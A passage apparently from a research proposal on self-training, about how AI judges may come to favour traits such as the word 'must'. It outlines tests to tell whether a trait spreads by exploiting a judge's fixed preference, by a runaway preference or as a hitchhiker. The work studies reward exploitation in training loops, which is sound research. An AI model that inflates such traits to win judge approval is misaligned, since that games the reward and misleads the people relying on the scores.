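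Researchers would also need to estimate how much each judge's score rises with a trait when answers are otherwise equal, because average scores don't show which trait the judge has come to favour. They should compare judges on the same set of answers, since even a judge with fixed weights can seem to change if the answers change.

If a trait such as the word "must" spread by exploiting a fixed preference, the original judge would already reward it, and later judges would reward it about as strongly. In a runaway, each judge would reward it more strongly than the last, even when scoring the same answers. If the trait were a hitchhiker, it would spread even though no judge favoured it when comparing otherwise equal answers.

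A rising preference would still not prove that the trait and the preference drove each other. Testing that would also require comparing runs that use a frozen early judge with runs that use a frozen late judge, and training a model, without any judging, on answers with more of the trait.

Parts of the test already exist. Zhou had the original judge score answers from before and after training, which fills the first row of the table. Nik Khah and Bahreini developed a way to use every saved model as a judge, including base models that can't follow instructions. They gave each model two stories and compared the probabilities it assigned to "A" and "B" as the next token. Their check with scrambled stories would show which judges are too unreliable to include.

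Zhou also ran five rounds of self-training, with 128 test questions after each round. For one such run, six saved models would each judge six sets of 128 answers, giving 4,608 verdicts in total.
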